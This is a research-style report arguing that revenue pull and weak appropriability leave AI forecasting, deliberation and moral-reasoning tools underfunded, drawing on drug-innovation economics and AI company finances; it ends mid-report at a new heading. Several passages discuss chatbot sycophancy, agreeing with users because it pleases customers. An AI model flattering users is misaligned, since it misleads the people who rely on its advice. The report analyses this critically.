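# Why commercial incentives underfund AI tools for forecasting, deliberation and moral reasoning

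## What epistemic and strategic AI applications are, and what "underfunded" means

An epistemic application is an AI tool that helps people find out what is true or likely, typically a forecaster, fact-checker or argument analyzer. A strategic application helps people or institutions choose and coordinate well on high-stakes questions, such as by analyzing a policy, playing out a scenario or helping two sides negotiate. A small group of researchers and funders argues that the AI industry will build too few of both, because its revenue comes mostly from coding agents, workplace tools and consumer assistants.

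Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for speeding up such tools in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) offered money for them on similar grounds in a *Request for Proposals* that closed in February 2026. Critics answer that markets or better general models will supply the tools anyway, or that the money spent so far has achieved little. Much of this dispute depends on which tools count and what each side means by "underfunded".

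### What the tools do

The forecaster is the most developed of them. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a trial of a forecaster made by the company FutureSearch. The blogger asked how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the program had started three subordinate AI agents and opened 16 websites. After five minutes, it gave an estimate of 7%, with a written explanation and 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A rival program from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the question.

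This is judgmental forecasting: estimating probabilities by weighing evidence when data alone do not settle the answer. Nobody can grade the answer about colds until 2040, but on questions that resolve within months, the best programs are now about level with the best people. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported in September that an AI had for the first time won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance.

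A product like this has two layers, a base model and the software around it, often called a scaffold. The base model here is a general-purpose system, such as GPT or Claude, that a large company has trained and thousands of other programs also use. The scaffold directs the model through each step of the task. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a scaffold in which AI agents search the news, a supervisor agent reconciles conflicting forecasts, and a statistical correction offsets the model's consistent biases. A charity or start-up can afford to write a scaffold but not to train a leading base model, so most funding proposals concern the scaffold and the data and tests that improve it.

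A fact tracer follows a claim back through its chain of sources and reports where it first came from. (A fact-checker also gives a verdict.) *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a limited version for scientists. The program splits an AI's answer and the underlying papers into single claims, matches them, and marks which claims in the answer lack support and which claims in the papers the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text with PaperTrail and with an ordinary interface that only gave citations. They trusted the AI less when they used PaperTrail, but relied on the AI's text just as much. The study was small and participants worked under time pressure, but it suggests that the information such tools provide may not lead to better decisions.

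Deliberation tools help a group exchange reasons, find common ground or reach a considered decision. One that Coefficient Giving hoped to fund would read a transcript of a debate and suggest bets that the participants could make with each other, replacing a vague disagreement with specific questions that can be settled. Negotiation aids are related tools for parties with opposed interests. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) outlines one in which an AI agent bargains for each side, while both sides privately tell a neutral system what they would accept and it searches for a deal. Two governments that would each slow down a risky project if the other did could use it to discover this without either having to admit it first.

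For moral reasoning, the same series proposes a Socratic coach. If a manager were unsure whether to report a colleague, for example, the coach would ask questions that brought out her own reasons. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also envision more ambitious AI that works directly on hard philosophical problems. Companies already sell forecasters, but Forethought's series presents the coach and the automated negotiator as designs for others to build.

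### Where the boundary runs

Lukas Finnveden offered a way to tell these tools from the rest of AI in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He separates understanding from building. Forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy are his central cases of understanding; coding, AI research, biological research and robotics are his central cases of building. He sees four differences between them:

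- Builders usually get better feedback from the world, since a program runs or it doesn't.
- Precise mathematical models are easier to make in technical work, and more useful there.
- Technical problems divide into specialised parts, while understanding draws on untidy information from many fields at once.
- Questions of understanding are more often political, so whoever answers them has to correct for bias.

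Finnveden grants that all four have exceptions, and forecasting is a large one. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) points out that forecasting questions resolve and anyone can then score the predictions, which gives developers something to train on. Only forecasts that reach more than about a year ahead lack that feedback. The distinction is best treated as a matter of degree. It is useful because it suggests that money could speed up understanding more than building. Finnveden suspects, but isn't confident, that this would be good, because new technologies bring accidents and misuse.

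Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt instead group applications by purpose. Their epistemic cluster contains forecasting, fact-checking and AI for philosophy. Their coordination cluster contains negotiation aids, treaty verification systems, and monitoring that reveals only what the parties have agreed to reveal. Another cluster, "risk-targeted" applications, covers automated AI safety research, information security and screening for dangerous pathogens. These tools protect against particular risks rather than helping people judge or agree, so they are neither epistemic nor strategic applications in the sense used above.

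Some systems, such as models that trade shares, are hard to classify under any scheme. A trading model makes predictions, perhaps very good ones, but Finnveden observes that its developer might see only projected prices and nothing of what the model had learned about the world. Coefficient Giving also separates financial trading from judgmental forecasting, because trading models usually run on large sets of structured data. The distinction has blurred, however, as FutureSearch claims to be beating the stock market, and Preseen's founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the betting exchange Kalshi in seven months. The sensible test is what the system produces and who gets it, so the same system is an epistemic application when it gives a person a probability with reasons and a trading business when it places bets for its owner.

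General chatbots are even harder to classify, because millions of people ask them for advice. If they all counted, the field would not be short of money. But the definition covers only tools whose purpose is to help people find out what is true, and a general assistant has many purposes, some of which conflict with that one. Coefficient Giving expects companies to remove glaring factual errors on their own but to leave subtler faults that do not hurt sales. Its clearest example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which pleases customers in mild doses. A project to measure or reduce a chatbot's sycophancy therefore belongs in the category, even though the chatbot itself does not.

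Literature-search tools easily pass the test for an epistemic application, but opinions differ on how important they are. Finnveden thinks software that automates a highly structured review, such as finding and combining medical trials, is too narrow to speed up strategic thinking much. Strong sales of literature-search tools would therefore show little about whether anyone will pay for policy analysis.

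### Three senses of "underfunded"

In the simplest sense, a tool is underfunded if it gets little money in absolute terms. This is easy to measure, but it doesn't necessarily show that the tool needs more money, because some useful tools are cheap. On the social network X, Community Notes adds context to a misleading post once readers from across the political spectrum rate the note helpful, and AI programs now draft some of the notes. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) estimates that examining a post and drafting a note costs roughly 1 to 10 cents. For a post with 10,000 readers, the upper figure is a thousandth of a cent per reader.

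*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested an AI writer of Community Notes on X and found that 13% of its notes earned the "helpful" rating, against 18% of human notes, although the rating system puts AI writers at some disadvantage. The AI still had a higher success rate than about 85% of individual human writers. People make the final decision about which notes appear, as *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) explains. A tool like this could run on a very small budget without being underfunded.

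Economists would be more likely to call a tool underfunded when it gets less money than its social benefit would justify, meaning that one more dollar would bring more than a dollar of benefit, whoever receives it. This is common with public goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others, and which the maker cannot easily withhold from people who do not pay. Forethought compares epistemic tools with weather satellites. Almost nobody looks at the satellite data, but many people get better forecasts because of it. Benefits that reach people who did not pay are called spillovers, and the smaller the share of a tool's benefit that its maker can collect, the weaker the commercial reason to build it.

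A tool can attract plenty of money and still be underfunded by this test. Forecasting may be an example. If traders pay well for price forecasts but nobody pays for forecasts of a new law's effects, the industry as a whole will look well funded even though the part that serves the public is too small.

Lastly, money can come too late to be useful. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that markets will produce most of the valuable applications fairly soon after they become feasible. They think extra effort might bring the most lucrative ones forward by only weeks or months, and poorly rewarded ones by many months or even years. Counterfactual acceleration is how much earlier a tool arrives because of a given investment. Suppose a negotiation aid will be ready in 20 months on present funding and in 14 with an extra grant. The grant makes a difference to talks held in month 16, but not to talks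 in month 10, when the tool wouldn't be ready even with the grant, or in month 24, when it would exist anyway.

So a tool might eventually receive all the funding its benefits justify, but too late to help with the decision for which people most needed it. A lack of early demand can cause the same delay. Forethought expects that governments and companies won't want some strategic tools until the tools are quite good, so someone else would have to pay for the early versions before these buyers spend anything.

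### The argument in four premises

Those who want more spending rarely set their case out in steps, but it needs at least these four claims.

1. Development follows revenue. AI companies put their effort where they expect the largest sales, a tendency known as revenue pull. The relevant evidence is what the companies sell and how they divide staff and computing power. Heavy spending by a company on deliberation tools that it had no prospect of selling would count against the premise.

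2. These tools earn little relative to their worth. Part of this is a matter of record, since some of the tools have prices: Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, licenses its software to other organisations for a fee, and FutureSearch charges by use. Worth is much harder to establish, because it depends on whether people decide better with the tool than without it. Critics who say that past spending achieved little are attacking this half of the premise, and the PaperTrail experiment gives them some support.

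3. General progress will not supply the tools soon enough. Comparisons between plain base models and the same models inside a scaffold bear on this. According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus estimated that a good forecasting scaffold was worth nine months of progress in base models. Either side can use that number, since nine months is a real lead and also a short one. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) concedes that market forces or better technology may overtake much of this work, and replies that even a brief lead can matter if it comes at a crucial time.

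4. Other funders do not fill the gap. Here the evidence is grant records, government budgets and contracts, and what AI companies spend without expecting a return.

The first two premises show only that there is a gap in the market. If next year's general models will close it, or a foundation already has, there is no case for new funding. The premises can also be true of one tool and false of another. They look weakest for AI forecasters, which can compete in tournaments and try to beat markets, and stronger for moral reasoning aids, which can do neither.

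All four also rest on the assumption that having the tools sooner would do more good than harm. Forethought itself warns that coordination tools could help small cliques take and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could be used for extortion. A funder who took those dangers seriously might accept every premise and still decline to fund some of the tools.

### How to count the money

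Published sums for this field are not comparable as they stand. Four distinctions have to come before any addition.

A grant counts as a payment only once the funder has paid it out. Until then it is a pledge, even if the award is signed. For example, Coefficient Giving planned to award $8 million to $10 million through its call for proposals, but announced on February 25, 2026 that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. The original figure counts as a pledge.

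Funding figures also cover different periods. Grants under the same call were expected to range from $100,000 to $1 million, for projects lasting six months to two years. A two-year grant of $1 million averages $500,000 a year, so comparing the full amount with a company's annual budget overstates the yearly funding by a factor of two. Multi-year grants should be divided by their length in years, or reported with their length if the payment schedule is unknown. Shorter projects should be counted at their actual cost. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks, and scaling them up to a full year would overstate spending.

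This report separates funding for building tools from funding for research about them. Coefficient Giving invited proposals to build fact-checkers and argument analyzers, as well as proposals to study whether AI models are truthful, consistent and aware of their limits. Funding counts as tool-building if it is meant to produce something that people outside the project can use for their own questions. Tests, benchmarks and experiments count as research about tools, even if they later help someone build a better one. If a grant pays for both and the funder gives no breakdown, this report labels the full amount "mixed".

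Counting incidental spending would distort a funding total the most. Spending is dedicated if the payer named an epistemic or strategic application as its purpose, and incidental if it benefits such tools only as a by-product, as when a company trains a general model that also forecasts well, or a trading firm improves its predictions for its own trading. Incidental spending can greatly affect whether the tools get built, so it is relevant to the third premise, but it does not belong in a total of what funders have given. Any share of a base model's training cost assigned to forecasting would be a guess, and would probably exceed all the dedicated grants combined.

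## How revenue steers what AI companies build

Economists have a theory of why development would follow revenue, as the first premise holds, and they have tested it most carefully on medicines.

### The market-size effect

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the theory of directed technical change, which explains which technologies people invent, in a series of papers that began in 1998. Inventors who seek profit favor inventions that help to produce something scarce and expensive (the price effect) and inventions that have more buyers (the market-size effect). Market size matters because the cost of research doesn't depend on the number of customers. Designing a drug for a thousand patients can cost as much as designing one for a million.

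Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, set out a simple version of the theory for medicines. Suppose one class of drug has yearly sales of *S*, and the firm with the best drug keeps a share *m* of them as profit. It earns *mS* a year until a rival invents something better. If rivals spend *z* a year on research, and each dollar yields new drugs at a rate *δ*, the leader loses its position at the rate *δz*. With an interest rate of *r*, the leading position is worth

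*V* = *mS* / (*r* + *δz*).

Firms keep joining the race until a dollar of research brings in exactly a dollar of expected value, so that *δV* = 1. Putting the two together gives the amount of research:

*z* = *mS* − *r*/*δ*, or zero if that is negative.

Suppose $100 million of research produces one new drug on average, the leader keeps half of sales, and the interest rate is 5%. A drug class with sales of $100 million a year then attracts $45 million of research. One with sales of $20 million attracts $5 million, and one with sales of $10 million attracts none. So a product with modest sales can get no research, even if it would do its users a lot of good, because sales measure only what people pay. Acemoglu and Linn mention the economist Michael Kremer's argument that there is too little research on malaria because the people who catch it have little money.

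The same equation allows for a rival explanation. *δ* can differ between drug classes because some diseases are scientifically harder than others. If the differences are large, they will determine where research goes, and market size will hardly matter. For AI, this would mean that companies work on coding because it is easy to improve.

In the simplest version of Acemoglu and Linn's model, firms do not invest before a market grows, because a competitor would overtake their product by the time the customers arrived. But if research has diminishing returns within each period, firms start early because they gain by spreading it out. Forethought worries that some strategic tools will have no buyers until the tools are already good. That would be a harder case than either, because the market would not grow unless someone invested first.

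### What the drug studies found

A correlation between sales and research is weak evidence that larger markets attract more research, because good drugs also increase sales. Acemoglu and Linn therefore needed a change in market size that scientific progress hadn't caused. They used the ageing of the baby boomers, the large generation born in the United States after the Second World War. For each class of drug, they worked out how use varied with age, held that pattern fixed, and calculated how much changes in population and income alone would have changed the size of the market over about 30 years. They then compared this potential market with the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved.

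When the potential market for a class of drug grew by 1%, about 4% more new non-generic drugs entered it. This large effect is less surprising given a second set of data, which suggested that actual sales also grew by about 4% when the potential market grew by 1%. New drugs therefore rose roughly in proportion to sales. The result also held for the 442 drugs whose active ingredients were new to the American market, so companies were doing more than making variants of old products.

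Later work found a weaker effect. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, used newer methods and data, and estimated that 1% more expected revenue brings only 0.23% more innovation. This makes a big difference to the argument about AI. Suppose the market for policy analysis is a tenth the size of the market for coding. If innovation is proportional to sales, policy analysis gets a tenth as much of it. On the lower estimate it gets 59% as much, which is hardly neglect. (The calculation assumes that the same percentage applies across a tenfold difference, and it may not.)

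There is also evidence that revenue has less influence on basic science than on products. In 2006 the US government began paying for older Americans' prescriptions through Medicare Part D, which enlarged the market for the drugs they take. *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, by Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, found no effect on biomedical research over the next decade.

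Drugs are an imperfect comparison, because a drug company can aim its research at one disease, while an AI company trains one base model for many uses. Acemoglu and Linn report that their result holds even when much research leads to a different drug from the one intended, as when work on angina and high blood pressure led to Viagra. A closer parallel may be a single product that engineers can improve in several ways. Acemoglu and Linn describe a study by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins of air conditioners sold at Sears. Between 1960 and 1980, the air conditioners became much cheaper but not much more efficient. In the next decade, costs barely changed but efficiency improved a great deal. Newell and colleagues attributed this shift to higher energy prices, which give customers more reason to want an efficient air conditioner.

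### Where the money comes from

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published its accounts in October 2026, ahead of its initial public offering. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). An amended filing added third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, more than in the first half (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

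Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from large organisations. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, reports from the amended filing that about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year brought in 74% of revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and that its five biggest customers account for about a quarter of its revenue.

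How much of this comes from coding is harder to establish. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code, its coding agent, had a run rate (current sales scaled up to a full year) of more than $2.5 billion (quoted in Willison 2026). That figure had more than doubled since the start of January, so it was at most about $1.3 billion at New Year. Sacra puts the whole company's run rate at that time at $9 billion, which would make Claude Code about a seventh of sales. The true share of coding was higher, perhaps much higher, because this fraction leaves out sales to customers who build separate coding products on Anthropic's models.

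AI companies earn little from each office worker who doesn't write code. Those with Claude Enterprise accounts spend less than $75 a month on average (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). In *Anthropic's IPO*, Lorica (2026) gives a reason coding might stay ahead. When software gets cheaper, companies may build more of it, whereas an insurer that processes claims faster has no more claims to process. Lorica is warning investors who expect other office work to grow as coding did, but the argument also implies that the gap in market size between the two could widen.

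OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a larger consumer business. Leaked financial documents cited in TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) put its 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its research and development spending at $19.18 billion. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, of whom about 50 million paid. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, helped by demand for newer models and enterprise products. These revenue totals do not separate business customers from consumers.

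Published breakdowns of Anthropic's revenue sort it by payment method, customer size, sales channel and model age, but not by task. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much comes from writing code, let alone from advice about a policy or a negotiation. OpenAI's research total is no more informative, because it combines work on every ability.

Even a perfect breakdown wouldn't separate cause from effect, a problem Acemoglu and Linn also faced with drugs. Coding sells partly because the models are good at it, so high sales could result from past effort as well as encourage future effort. Nobody has found an equivalent of the baby boom for AI, a change in demand unrelated to what the models could do. The best evidence comes from particular decisions. In 2026, with costs far above revenue, OpenAI shut down its video generator Sora. Around the same time, its leaders signalled a tighter focus on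 core products, especially those for developers and business users. TechSpot links these choices to the cost of running the business. This is a fairly clear example of revenue steering what a company builds, although one episode at one company can't show how strong the effect is in general.

### What people use assistants for

Usage is distributed very differently from revenue. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software to classify about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts. People asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, and in 40% they asked the assistant to produce something, such as an email or a program. Only about 4% of messages were about computer programming, and by mid-2025 more than 70% were unrelated to work.

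Coding makes up a much larger share of Claude's use. Anthropic's September 2025 *Economic Index* report found that computing and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 36% of conversations in the Claude app and 44% of traffic from customers who connect their own software to the model.

The 49% classed as asking includes requests for recipes as well as questions about whether to leave a job, so it doesn't measure demand for epistemic applications. The study also left out business accounts, and both sets of figures predate the agents that companies adopted in 2026. Still, advice is clearly one of the main things people want from a chatbot, so lack of interest can't explain why companies would neglect it.

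Pricing explains more, because a coding task can bring in far more money than a request for advice. According to Sacra, usage charges supplied 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions 21%. Anthropic bills usage by the token, a fragment of a word, and its Opus 5.5 model costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. Writing an answer to a question about a job offer might take 1,500 tokens and bring in 3 cents. A coding agent that reads 2 million tokens of a company's software and writes 100,000 would bring in $10, or about 300 times as much, before any discount for repeated input. Most people who ask for advice have a free account or a flat monthly plan, so each extra question costs the company money without adding revenue.

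Judgment can use a lot of tokens too. The forecast about colds that Astral Codex Ten bought from FutureSearch cost $8, nearly as much as the coding job in this example. But a software company can order coding jobs continually, while few people want to buy forecasts that often. Advertising, which OpenAI has begun to test in ChatGPT, might make casual questions profitable. But advertisers pay for attention, and an answer can hold someone's attention without being right.

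### From sales to abilities

Revenue affects what a model can do through a series of decisions inside the company, starting with those of its product teams. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 and followed it in January 2026 with Cowork, an agent that applies similar abilities to office work. Anthropic (2026) said that it launched more than thirty products and features that month, and that the skills behind Claude Code were opening up financial and data analysis, sales, cybersecurity and scientific discovery. Companies already have budgets for nearly all of these fields. Anthropic has pursued such fields even when this meant competing with its own customers. When it entered contract review with Claude for Legal, Spellbook, which sold a competing product built on Claude, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI, according to a Forbes report cited by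 Sacra.

Companies whose products have many users then learn where those products fail. Developers reject edits, agents give up halfway through tasks, and large customers complain. Even if a contract forbids a company to train on a customer's data, the company's engineers learn what to fix. Lorica has argued that AI teams should worry less about defending individual models and more about what they learn from using them. A deliberation tool that nobody has bought generates no complaints, so its weaknesses are harder to find.

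Engineers can turn failures into training environments, which are practice settings where a model attempts a task and receives a score. An environment might be a copy of a software project with a known bug or a set of spreadsheets with an accounting error. Good environments take time to build, so teams have reason to start with the work their biggest customers want done. Code also has verifiable rewards, which makes training easier because a computer can easily check whether a program passes its tests.

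The company also decides what counts as a better model by choosing a set of benchmarks, which become targets for everyone working on the next release. The commercial pressure on this choice is intense. Lorica notes that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and Sacra reports that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work to whichever has the better model for a task. A company could lose large customers within months if its model fell behind at coding, but it would probably lose none of them if the model gave slightly worse help with a moral dilemma, because those customers never compared models on that.

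Finally, every project needs computing power, which is scarce. Anthropic has at times wanted more than cloud providers would supply, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. In the third quarter it paid so much for short-term capacity that it made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit the quarter before. By Sacra's figures, it also owes $69.8 billion under its purchase and lease agreements in the year from September 30, while many of its customers pay by use and can leave at any time. A researcher who wants chips for a project without sales has to compete with this demand and these financial commitments.

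The beginning and end of this sequence are well documented, but the middle is partly inference, because AI companies do not publish the mix of tasks they train on or how much computing power each ability gets. Anthropic also invests ahead of sales in at least one field, through its own life-sciences laboratory. In one project, the company had about 950 Claude agents search biological data for 21 hours, which helped identify an enzyme system whose function is still unknown. Sacra notes that Anthropic has not reported significant revenue from scientific research. The laboratory is still consistent with revenue pull, if that means a response to expected sales, because drug companies are obvious future customers.

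### Whether the mission changes the direction

AI companies would object that revenue is only a means to other goals. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) cites on its cover the company's legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and its stated public benefit of responsibly developing advanced AI. On this view, revenue from coding agents funds work that the market would never support.

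Anthropic could afford to build epistemic tools. It had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and a $100 million programme would take less than a tenth of 1% of that. But a company's mission affects what it builds only if it reserves people and computing power for projects regardless of what they earn. Otherwise the mission explains why the company wants money, but customers still determine what it builds to get it. A commitment to develop AI responsibly also doesn't imply any particular interest in forecasting or deliberation, because a company could honour it by spending everything it could spare on making its models safe.

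The other objection is that an AI company would put coding first even without customers, because it speeds up the company's own research. Mowshowitz reads the filing this way, taking Anthropic's core business plan to be "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. He reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. If he is right, sales only partly explain the emphasis on coding, and new demand for other tools would have a harder time changing it. If a group of governments offered to buy as much policy analysis as the world now buys in code, the market-size effect would favour the two equally. An AI company would still prefer coding, because a better coding agent also helps it build its next model.

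This second motive could help in one way. AI research involves choosing which experiments to run as well as writing code, and that choice requires predicting results from incomplete evidence, much as a forecaster does. A company that wanted AI to take over its research would therefore have reason to train that kind of judgment even without a paying customer. However, its practice questions would be unusually easy to learn from. An experiment on a small model can give an answer within days, while the effects of a new law may take years to appear, and people may never agree on what they were.

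## Why the value of good judgment is hard to charge for

If AI companies build what they expect to sell, they will put the most effort into the most useful tools only where those tools also sell best. The second premise is that sales are a poor guide to usefulness for epistemic and strategic applications, because people gain far more from these tools than anyone will pay for them. Between 1959 and 1973, economists worked out why this might happen, mostly with scientific research in mind.

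### Who benefits and who pays

Richard Nelson's 1959 paper *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* is about research done with no particular product in mind. When such research succeeds, it often has practical uses in many fields, but the company that paid for it may work in only a few of them. This is less of a problem for a company with very broad interests. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) recounts one of Nelson's examples, the chemical company Du Pont. Du Pont let Wallace Carothers explore a new field of chemistry because it expected to have some use for almost any discovery there, and the work eventually led to nylon.

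Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons why private companies would spend too little on invention of any kind. Invention is risky, the inventor can collect only part of the benefit as revenue (economists call this share appropriability), and information costs the same to produce however many people use it. Once the information exists, everyone who could use it should have it for the cost of passing it on, which is close to zero, but producers earn nothing at that price.

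Patents help only partly. Arrow imagined tests showing that a certain metal resists heat. In principle, everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance could pay the discoverer. But someone who then tests related metals has also used the discovery, as has anyone who benefits from those later tests, and no patent office could trace all these uses.

Risk probably matters least for the leading AI companies because, as Arrow observed, a large corporation with many small projects acts as its own insurer. The other two reasons apply strongly to answers to public questions. Suppose an AI forecaster estimates that a proposed housing law would raise rents by 10%. The first customer can repeat the estimate in a sentence, and a newspaper can print it. If legislators drop the law, tenants save money without paying the forecaster. By contrast, most of what a coding agent writes fits one customer's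 software and is of little use to anyone else.

The company that makes an AI forecaster can still refuse to run it for people who don't pay. It loses control only of answers that other people also want. When a manufacturer asks whether its supplier will deliver on time, the answer matters mainly to that manufacturer, which will pay accordingly.

Tools for public deliberation are hard to sell because people can benefit from them without paying. If a town of 50,000 people uses one to choose a tram route, and 300 residents take part, a better route benefits all 50,000, including those who ignored the debate. No single resident therefore has much reason to pay for the tool. The council could buy it for everyone, but its members would benefit no more than other residents, and some may prefer to control the decision themselves.

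The benefit of moral advice often goes to someone other than the person who asks for it. If a coach helps a manager see that she should report a colleague's misconduct, her report protects the people he was mistreating. The manager has to pay for the coach and then make the report, so she may be willing to pay more for an app that reassures her.

### What the buyer can judge

Even people who would gladly pay for information have trouble deciding how much to pay. Arrow described a paradox in which a buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth until she has it, and by then she has no need to buy it. He thought buyers might rely on the average value of similar information in the past. A forecaster with an unusually important warning would then get the price of an ordinary one, and the people who most needed the warning couldn't know to offer more.

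Free trials and track records reduce this problem. A company can try a coding agent on its own programs before it signs a contract, and it can look up how an AI forecaster did in tournaments. But a track record shows only average quality, which Arrow's buyer already relied on. The town council has less evidence, because earlier debates were about other subjects and involved other people.

Some products remain hard to judge after the sale. Economists call clothes search goods because a shopper can inspect them before buying, and wine an experience good because a drinker learns whether it is good by drinking it (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality remains uncertain even after the customer has used them. For example, the owner of a repaired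 car knows that it runs, but not whether it needed the new part. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes customers' worry that they have paid for work that the expert never did or that nobody needed.

A single forecast is a credence good. If a program gives a bank a 20% chance of failing and the bank survives, the true chance may have been 20% or 2%. A buyer needs a long series of forecasts to tell a careful forecaster from a careless one. If a program gives a 10% chance to events that happen 20% of the time, a buyer would need roughly 60 resolved questions to be fairly sure that the gap was more than bad luck. A company that asked four such questions a year would need 15 years. A tournament can collect that many answers in a season, so forecasts bought or tested in bulk become something like an experience good. The amount of work behind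 each one is still hard to judge. Whoever paid for the forecast about colds couldn't easily have told whether all 212 sources improved it or whether 20 would have been enough.

People who take part in a mediated debate know whether they felt heard, but they never see what the town would have decided without it. Moral advice is an even clearer credence good. No later event will settle whether the manager was right to report her colleague, and thoughtful friends may disagree about it. But she can judge whether the coach's questions helped her state her own reasons, which is most of what Forethought's design is meant to do.

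People still spend enormous sums on doctors, lawyers and mechanics, and Arrow himself compared research contracts to professional services, in which the seller promises "not so much a specific result as his best judgment". But sellers compete on what buyers can see, such as speed, confidence and a pleasant manner, because accuracy that buyers cannot see brings in no extra money. This gives an economic reason for the sycophancy that worries Coefficient Giving. Spillovers can explain why nobody builds a tool, while the credence problem better explains why people buy bad ones. It also suggests that independent tests of the advice chatbots already give might do more good than another adviser.

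### Two products

In a hypothetical example, two products each cost $10 million to build. A coding agent creates $100 million of benefit, and its maker collects 20% of that. A public-policy forecaster creates $500 million of benefit, and its maker collects 1%.

| | Coding agent | Policy forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total benefit | $100 million | $500 million |
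| Share the maker collects | 20% | 1% |
| Revenue | $20 million | $5 million |
| Maker's profit or loss | $10 million profit | $5 million loss |
| Benefit minus cost | $90 million | $490 million |

A company will build the coding agent rather than the forecaster, even though the forecaster would do more than five times as much good. If a product costs *c* to build and creates a total benefit *B*, of which its maker collects a share *s*, the maker will build it when *sB* > *c*. Society gains whenever *B* > *c*. When *sB* < *c* < *B*, the product is worth building, but no company will pay to build it.

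A subsidy of just over $5 million would make the forecaster profitable, which might be enough for a charity or a start-up with no more profitable project. An AI company whose engineers could build either product would need more than $15 million, because it would also give up a $10 million profit on the coding agent. The larger figure is more realistic for the leading companies because engineers and chips are scarce.

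Taxes add a further cost, because they discourage some useful activity. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, include it in their test of a worthwhile subsidy: the benefit must exceed the cost of the product plus the harm that the extra taxes do. Suppose each dollar of tax does 30 cents of harm. The $5 million subsidy then does $1.5 million of harm, and the forecaster passes the test if it creates more than $11.5 million of benefit. Whoever estimated $500 million could have been wrong by a factor of 40. The $15 million subsidy leaves less room for error, because the forecaster now takes the place of a coding agent with a net benefit of $90 million. It has to create more than $104.5 million, so the estimate can be too high by a factor of nearly five. (Both calculations hold the forecaster's revenue at $5 million.)

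The room for error matters because the funder can't observe the $500 million either. A customer who pays for a coding agent shows that she expects to gain from it, but people who read free forecasts reveal very little about what the forecasts are worth to them.

The maker could also raise its share by selling the forecasts to a few subscribers who kept them secret. Suppose this reduced the benefit to $60 million, of which the maker collected 25%. Revenue would be $15 million, and the company would build the forecaster without a subsidy, but $440 million of benefit would be lost. Arrow pointed out that the more completely an inventor manages to charge for information, the less other people use it.

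A grant to a company that keeps its forecasts secret has the same drawback. Nelson's original paper favoured universities and public laboratories for basic research because they were more used to publishing their results. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of that paper, but he had come to dislike explanations that treat such institutions only as a response to market failure. We can know that a market does something badly without knowing who would do it better. For the policy forecaster, the candidates include universities, statistical offices and AI companies with a grant.

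### Whether judgment spills over more than code

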